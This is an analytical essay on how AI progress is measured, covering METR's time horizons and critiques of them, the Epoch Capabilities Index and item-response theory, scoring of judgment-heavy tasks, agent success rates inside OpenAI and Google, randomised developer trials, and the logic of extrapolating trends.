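On METR's chart, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks covers the same distance as going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI systems and found that they are not.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks and the ability of 26 models using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. METR's logistic curve in effect assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, and found that it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight everywhere else. A task that takes a person half an hour is thus hardly more difficult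 for an AI system than one that takes a few minutes, so a slight improvement can take a model from completing the shorter tasks to completing the longer ones.

To check whether the bend was real, they hid some families of tasks and predicted the results. The bent line did better than a straight one on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it fitted models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes more closely. For some of these models, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era, the new time horizon estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

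This changes the results for earlier models more than for the strongest ones, where the bent and straight lines give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into minutes, and stretched the scale to fit, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore show accurately how ability has grown, but with somewhat inaccurate labels in minutes around the flat stretch.

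The straight line is an assumption for longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily from one day to one month of human work. If difficulty levels off again in that range, horizons could shoot up without much improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. Researchers could detect such a bend only once they had enough tasks of those lengths.

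Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a broader objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that benchmark results may be able to rank models but not measure how much better one is than another, since a small increase in score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. On this view, the question of whether AI progress is speeding up may have no definite answer.

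The time horizon is less exposed to this objection than most scores, because hours of work have a meaning outside the test. An employer can compare the cost of five hours of an engineer's time with that of half an hour. METR found that the task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled every few months. The objection does rule out the common paraphrase that AI ability doubles that often, because how much ability each doubling adds depends on the scale chosen for ability. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a case where task length and ability do not increase together.

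### Self-contained tasks

METR's tasks come with full instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, project or earlier conversation, so neither the person nor the agent has a head start. Because the people it times work without such background knowledge, METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says that its times probably overestimate how long experts take to do equivalent work in their own jobs.

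A newcomer might need eight hours to make a software change that the regular maintainer could make in two. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then have a 50% chance of completing a change that takes the maintainer two hours. If this ratio is about the same for tasks of all lengths, the horizon's doubling time is unaffected. But long projects probably depend more on background knowledge than short ones do, in which case the horizon would grow more slowly in maintainer hours than METR's chart suggests.

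METR's own evidence indicates that tests on tidy tasks overstate the models' ability. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original paper, and in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Kwa says this is to be expected because benchmarks with automatic grading resemble the verifiable tasks that developers use to train models. He thinks it would be hard to make such a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance at all, because that would mean building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

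Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. This is a fair criticism, but more of the people sharing the graph than of the measure. METR doesn't present the horizon as a forecast of which jobs AI can do, and a benchmark that covered every kind of work would be even harder to time and score.

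The suite that Kwa describes has no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a person. This limitation gets more serious as horizons lengthen, because most projects that take people months require collaboration. Kwa asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project entirely alone, or only with the feedback a human employee would get from a manager. He says the question has no right answer because the suite has no such tasks.

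### Other kinds of work

A model's time horizon depends on the type of task. In 2025, METR applied the same method to other domains and found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent operates programs by looking at the screen, which Kwa attributes partly to poor perception. A model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes on such tasks. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is around two minutes.

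Exponential growth can close differences this large fairly quickly. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, and a factor of 100 is 6.6. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, so if visual computer use improves at the same rate as software, it lags by about three to four years at a doubling time of seven months, or about two years at four months. The comparison predates recent gains in vision, such as the improvement between the two versions of Claude Fable on *Humanity's First Exam*, so the gap may be a different size today.

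METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an average would describe few jobs well. Many jobs also mix domains. An office assistant who spends ten minutes writing a spreadsheet formula and five minutes clicking through an old booking system may need an agent that can do both, and the agent would struggle with the booking system.

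For some kinds of work, task length doesn't predict success well enough for a time horizon to be meaningful. OpenAI found that models' success rates on the freelance programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark were unrelated to the jobs' prices, which should roughly track the hours the work takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how well models do on them. They also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

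When the relationship is weak, the success curve is nearly flat, and small errors move the 50% point a long way. Suppose a tester's measured success rates are 5 percentage points too high around the middle of the curve. With the slope of 0.84 from the earlier example, the measured horizon is about 1.3 times the true one. With a slope of 0.1, a model with a true horizon of one hour would appear to have one of more than seven hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting task difficulty against human time alongside any new set of horizons, which would let readers see whether the curve is steep enough for the horizons to be useful.

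## Capability indexes that combine many tests

A capability index gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. Almost any test with a percentage score can contribute, and unlike a time horizon, the index doesn't require data on how long tasks take people. But such an index is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note, because its points don't correspond to hours of work or anything else outside the tests.

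### Why one benchmark can't show a long trend

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some of its questions right and some wrong. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and its data on three mathematics tests show harder tests taking over as easier ones saturate. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the small model Falcon-7B scored 7% in 2023 and GPT-4 scored 92%. GPT-4 scored 1% on a harder test modelled on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5 scored 87% on that test at medium effort, but 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

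GSM8K scores rose rapidly up to GPT-4, then barely changed because the test had become too easy. FrontierMath was so hard that scores barely rose until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 9%. Either test alone would understate progress in the years when its scores were nearly flat.

Averaging the three scores wouldn't solve the problem. Few models have taken every test, so the averages would cover different tests for different models. Adding a new, harder benchmark would also lower every model's average, even though none had got worse.

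### How item response theory works

Schools have the same difficulty when they compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks, gets round it by estimating ability and difficulty together. For AI models, the basic equation is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

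Suppose model A has a capability of 140 and model B has 150. An easier benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and a harder one has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2.

| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (140) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (150) | 88% | 50% |

Researchers have to work in the other direction, from scores to capabilities. Rearranging the equation gives

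*C* − *D* = (1/*a*) × ln(score/(1 − score))

On the easier benchmark, this puts A 10 points above the difficulty and B 20 points above it, so B is 10 points ahead of A. B scored 50% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals B's capability. We could predict that A would score 12% on the harder benchmark even if nobody had tested it there. B's scores on both benchmarks connect them, and a chain of such connections can link a model from 2023 to one from 2026 even if the two models have no benchmark in common.

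The example takes the slopes as known, but in practice researchers must estimate them too, which requires many more models. Slopes differ considerably. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

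The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Someone has to fix two points by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed its method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, to zero, which put GPT-5's capability at about 2.6. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

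Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, the benchmarks' makers and AI developers. Because developers may publish only their flattering results, Epoch AI wants scores from people who report them whatever the outcome. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to receive an ECI. The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so it does not force newer models to score higher.

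Epoch AI published the following estimates from data it accessed on September 1, 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 153 to 157 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159 to 165 |
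| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

Two later models scored well above these. GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The two fixed models have no interval because the other models' intervals describe their distance from these two, not because Epoch AI knows GPT-5's capability perfectly. Measuring from fixed models partly explains why intervals are narrow for models close to GPT-5 and wider for the newest ones.

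In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. It made the change to get better-justified uncertainty and to compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Epoch AI can now estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

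These probabilities assume that the equation is right and that the benchmarks are a fair selection. They also depend on how Epoch AI treats extreme scores. The equation can never produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, that score alone would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while recording it as 99% would put the model only 22 points above. A model's other scores reduce this difference, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects the index. The problem should grow as the best models achieve more perfect scores.

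When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the data can't show whether it is slightly or vastly too difficult. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Capability estimates are therefore least certain for the best models, which are the ones people are most interested in.

METR also has an index, the MCI, in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. METR models it separately from the time horizon. The MCI differs from the ECI mainly in purpose, because Epoch AI is trying to measure general capability, while METR's update concerns abilities that could speed up AI research and development. This narrower focus makes the MCI a poor guide to how well models would do other work, such as legal or clerical work.

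### Whether a point means the same everywhere on the scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, a steeper line on the chart means faster progress. Gregory Lewis, whose objection to the time horizon came up earlier, argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability supports this inference. His argument has four premises:

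1. To say that progress has sped up or is twice as fast, we need a scale with equal intervals, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.
2. Every available measure records something other than capability itself, such as correct answers or hours of human work.
3. We know only that more of the measured quantity generally goes with more capability, and not how much more.
4. A relationship of that kind preserves the order of models but can stretch some gaps and shrink others.

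A trend may look straight, accelerating or slowing depending on the scale used. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose that this relationship holds, that a model with an ECI of 130 has a 10-minute horizon, and that the ECI rises by 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI gives for the best reasoning models since September 2024. The ECI would then rise in a straight line, while the time horizon, plotted in minutes, would curve upward, reaching about 70 minutes after one year and about 8 hours after two.

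| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 144 | 158 |
| Time horizon | 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 8 hours |

Progress in the two years is equal on the ECI, but the second year's gain is about seven times the first year's when measured in hours. Both measures describe the same models, so no experiment on the models could show which description is correct.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are about 5 and 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, Lewis points out, we would get the odd result that the step between the two models exceeds all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step is 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

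The ECI looks more reasonable here, but the distances between its scores depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Under such a curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. We could stretch the capability scale unevenly and reshape every benchmark's curve to match, and the predicted scores would stay the same. Only the logistic assumption rules this out, and Lewis points out that real benchmarks fit logistic curves only approximately.

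He considers the exact shape of the curve a fairly minor problem, because other plausible curves would give much the same broad picture. He worries more that designers create benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If new benchmarks reward what new models have just become good at, the index can speed up when general progress has not. Even a perfect measure of how well models answer test questions might not measure the abilities the questions are supposed to test.

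Rescaling the ECI doesn't, however, change which of two models scores higher or when models reach a given score. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 came out. That lag is eight months however the ECI is stretched, so we can study whether trailing models are catching up without deciding how much capability a point represents.

Sudden changes are also harder to attribute to the scale than gradual ones. Stretching the scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it can't remove a sharp bend unless the amount of stretching changes sharply at the same score. This applies to the speed-up since 2024, which Epoch AI found on three of four measures. Lewis does identify a possible source of such a change in the scale, because many new reasoning benchmarks arrived at about the same time as reasoning models.

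Another reply is that separate measures agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

This is good evidence that the tests have something in common, but weak evidence that equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in capability. Lewis calculates that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, which omits the size of the gaps between them. Since a ranking without the gaps correlates this well, a high correlation can't show that the gaps are right. The ECI also matches time horizons only after taking a logarithm, and whether to take it is part of the dispute.

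The most useful reply is to connect an index to something people care about for its own sake. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* does this with demand for AI models. It combines the effect of capability on demand with the growth in the best models' capability into a single yearly rate, which is 2.27 with the paper's own index and 2.34 with the ECI. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses another such index to track the price of AI services of a given quality. The index's zero and unit are also arbitrary, but they don't affect the estimated change in price as long as the scale stays constant over time, which the paper tests.

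Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option. They don't show how much more capable one model is than another, because a small improvement can be worth more money than a large one. But a firm deciding whether to pay for an upgrade needs to know what the improvement is worth, not how large it is on some true scale of capability. Lewis's argument therefore works against the general claim that AI capability is growing twice as fast, but not against the same claim about a specific measure such as the ECI. Whether that narrower claim matters depends on what the measure predicts.

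### What one number hides

The equation gives each model a single capability score, so it can't represent a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at vision. Ho and colleagues accept that this is a simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their method explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. That is impressive for one number per model, but some models' actual scores could still differ greatly from the predicted ones.

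In an early version of the ECI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large reasoning budget and GPT-5 nano at medium effort both scored 139.2. Yet GPT-5 nano got 74% on the AIME-style math test and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 58%. For the two to tie overall, Claude must have done better on other tests than its index score would predict. A teacher who needs competition problems solved should prefer GPT-5 nano, but would see no difference between the models from the index alone.

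Some of these differences appear across whole families of models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

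Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one, which means it does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere. The cybersecurity index uses 34 extra benchmarks because the general index contains almost none in that field. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers with little effect on its general score.

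Epoch AI scales each of these separate indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering over the long run. They can show that one model or one company's models have moved ahead in a field.

Even an index for a single field combines average scores, so it doesn't show how consistent a model is. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Those models in particular will probably perform somewhat worse on unfamiliar work than the index suggests.

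## Performance in real work and on tasks that need judgment

The benchmarks behind a capability index mostly use tasks that come with complete instructions and that a program or another model can grade within minutes. Paid work often has neither feature. A researcher at a company, for example, relies on knowledge nobody has written down, has to decide what is worth doing, and may not learn for months whether the decision was right. Such work is hard to score, so there is less evidence about it and the evidence is messier.

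### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Testers can score the same AI-written code in two ways. Automatic scoring checks whether the code passes a set of tests. In holistic scoring, an experienced programmer reviews the whole result, including its documentation and whether colleagues could maintain it. As mentioned earlier, METR's agents did substantially worse under holistic scoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) cites a similar finding about SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software: many of the changes that pass its tests are not good enough for the projects to merge into their main code.

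Moderately stricter standards can greatly shorten a time horizon. Suppose reviewers reject three in ten of the solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length. A model then has to pass the tests 71% of the time for reviewers to accept half of its attempts. With the slope of 0.84 used earlier, it reaches that rate only on tasks about a third as long as its original 50% horizon. If reviewers reject four in ten, the horizon falls to about a seventh of the original. If they reject half, they accept fewer than 50% of the model's attempts on even the shortest tasks.

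Rejected code can still be useful. If a programmer can fix it in ten minutes, the agent may have saved most of a day, but a holistic score that records only acceptance or rejection counts the code as a failure. Strict holistic scoring can therefore understate how much an agent helps, although automatic scoring tends to overstate how much finished work the agent produces.

AI performance may also improve faster on benchmarks than in jobs because of how benchmark tasks are chosen. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may manage in one or two years, whereas the tasks in a job aren't chosen that way. Epoch AI warns that the measures on which it found faster progress since 2024 are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI companies have deliberately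 sought improvement. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Some benchmarks use tasks modelled on paid work. For GDPval, OpenAI collected assignments from many occupations, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis includes its own version, GDPval-AA, in its main index. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives that Google model an index score of 53, against a median of 26 for comparable models. But GDPval-AA is only one of ten tests in that version of the index, which also includes Humanity's Last Exam, so a high total doesn't establish that a model is good at paid work. Even realistic assignments usually come with the goal already chosen and the relevant files attached.

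### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgment, choosing ones relevant to automating AI research. In one, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers score the designs. The researchers are qualified to judge them because designing evaluations is a large part of METR's work. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and METR compares their performance with people's.

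Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives two results for the design task that seem to conflict. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

Both results can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. A competent design can still duplicate a test METR already has, or measure something nobody there needs to know. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, so this is an inference, but it is more plausible than METR contradicting itself. If it is right, models have improved noticeably in a year but still don't produce evaluations that METR would want to use.

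A complete lack of useful designs is hard to interpret without a human comparison. METR's staff might also find few useful proposals from newly hired researchers if they scrutinized them as closely. The rate of improvement is even harder to judge, since two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

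The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check whether an argument is good, so the standard ultimately has to come from human judgment. A model that notices a flaw the human judges missed could lose credit for it. This matters little while models are clearly worse judges than people, but it would make it hard to tell when a model had become better than its human judges.

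Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the Princeton reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks. Those results fit the explanation that developers train models mainly on tasks a program can check. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, shows a similar division. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

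### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents doing work that somebody needs done. OpenAI used its researchers' assignments to estimate how often agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of the table show the success rates that The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports for two ranges of task length, measured by the time a person would need.

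| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough calculations that use METR's logistic formula and treat every task as having the middle length of its range, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. Each month has only two success rates, just enough to determine a logistic curve, so they can't show whether that kind of curve suits these tasks. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are much shorter than any task in the data.

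With those reservations, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates for its own benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly changed. If the curves are roughly right, the agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give to agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had stayed the same. They may also have started giving agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by running the March agents on a sample of October's tasks.

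In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so "can carry out" must mean something much weaker than "can reliably carry out". The definition also leaves the choice of task to people, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

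The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from a small group, but they suggest that agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as code.

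Agents that fail on more than half of such tasks can still be worth a lot to people who can check their work. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in October would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so neither figure measures the value of the finished work.

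Checking that work also takes time. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find a sign error in a day, but it could take months to find out that a research direction was a poor choice.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it does find that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

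### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Naam found a 33-fold gap between projected task lengths and real work at OpenAI, and he puts the gap at Google at 41-fold. Both ratios are for an 80% success rate. The company figures come from agents' actual work, but the projected task lengths are estimates of the time horizon METR would find, converted from a model's ECI score.

Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, based on an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon in real work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, which suggests the rough calculation is not far off.

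The larger ratios overstate the gap between benchmarks and real work because they compare a company's agents with a stronger model than the one the agents ran on. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's work with an estimate for the same model its agents used. If the company figures are the same in both comparisons, the mismatch accounts for about a factor of four.

We can also check the gap without converting ECI scores. According to The Information's report, mentioned earlier, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data. So the conversion did not create the gap, although it looks smaller at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

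Part of the remaining difference arises because METR counts the hours that newcomers to a project need, while OpenAI counts those of researchers who presumably know the company's code and goals. Nobody has measured the right conversion factor, but if a newcomer needs four times as long, as in the earlier example of the software maintainer, a 40-hour METR task is equivalent to 10 hours of an insider's work, and the gap shrinks from 18-fold to between four- and fivefold.

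Critics have also objected that some tasks researchers assign to agents may be impossible. METR tries to remove unfair tasks from its suite, but an employer can assign one without knowing it. Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of assignments were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.84, its 80% horizon would be a fifth as long as without the impossible tasks. If more than 20% were impossible, the agent could never reach 80%.

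People would also fail at impossible tasks, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often researchers finish the same ones. METR's human times don't provide that rate because they come from successful attempts. The 12-minute figure therefore doesn't show that agents become less dependable than people on longer tasks.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which would make those two companies' agents a poor guide to the best ones. Naam uses little data from Anthropic and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI does. More detailed figures from Anthropic would help settle this.

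Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart, or a projection from it, as a list of jobs that agents can finish unaided at a company. His claim that real-world progress is much slower than the projections is less well supported, because it concerns the 80% horizon, which is more sensitive than the 50% horizon to impossible tasks and to the shape of the curve. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's data are compatible with growth about as fast as METR's long-run trend.

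### Trials with experienced developers

An agent's success rate doesn't show how much time it saves its user. METR tried to measure this in a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The best models of early 2025 had time horizons of one to two hours on METR's suite, so they could often complete substantial programming tasks on their own. They still slowed down people who knew their projects well. This is a good reason not to infer usefulness from a time horizon, but the result applies to the tools of that period.

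METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

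The follow-up suggests a speed-up, but both of its intervals include zero effect. METR also considers the central estimates a poor guide to the true effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that take five hours either way. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of a trial, the trial will find no saving.

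METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to persuade people to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some said that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had used AI. In those cases, the times with and without AI were not for equivalent work.

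METR thinks the follow-up probably understates how much AI helped. It believes AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The study therefore somewhat supports the view that the early slowdown had ended, but it is very little help in estimating the size of any speed-up that followed.

Surveys give much higher figures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI changed the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR expected this difference. Someone who uses AI to produce ten extra charts has worked much faster, but the charts may not be worth much.

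Respondents to one version of the question estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. They gave the first figure from memory, and the last is a guess. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that people had previously misjudged how much AI sped them up.

The returning developers' 18% reduction in time means they worked about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the threefold speed-up in the survey. The trial probably understated the effect and the survey may well have overstated it, so the typical speed-up could be anywhere between the two. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would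 make recruitment even harder, because anyone who joined might have to give up AI for the whole study.

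## The argument from extending past curves

Forecasts of AI ability often rest on extrapolation, which means extending a fitted trend beyond the data behind it. The argument for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure of AI performance has risen regularly for years.
2. Nothing in the data shows it slowing.
3. Regular trends usually continue for a while.
4. So the measure will probably keep rising at a similar rate over a stated period.

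The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. It is easy to use because it requires no theory of why the measure rises, but a forecaster who doesn't know what causes a trend can't tell when the cause is about to run out.

### How regular the past curves are

The time horizon best supports the first premise, because METR's chart covers models released since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates a model's horizon without using its release date, so it doesn't assume the steady growth the chart shows.

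However, part of the premise is true by construction. Charts like METR's usually fit the trend only to models that set a record when they came out, and a series of records can't fall. If progress stalled, the chart would show no new points rather than low ones. The evidence therefore lies in how fast and how evenly the records rise.

AI capability curves don't always rise evenly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points more. Anyone who extended that year's trend would have predicted almost no progress, but the record rose by 16 points over the following year.

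There was a shorter lull in the summer of 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June and still held it on September 1, when Epoch AI collected its data. By then the trend line had reached 165. Extending the line to mid-November gave 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, the top of that range. Epoch AI changed its method that month, but this made little difference to strong models' scores. A few months without a record, or a single very high score, is therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed down or sped up.

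### Exponential, faster and S-shaped curves

Forecasters also have to choose which curve to extend. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

A hyperbola grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 36 months, so the quantity would become infinite in three years. A real time horizon can't become infinite, so a hyperbola might describe the data well for a time, but it has to fail before that date.

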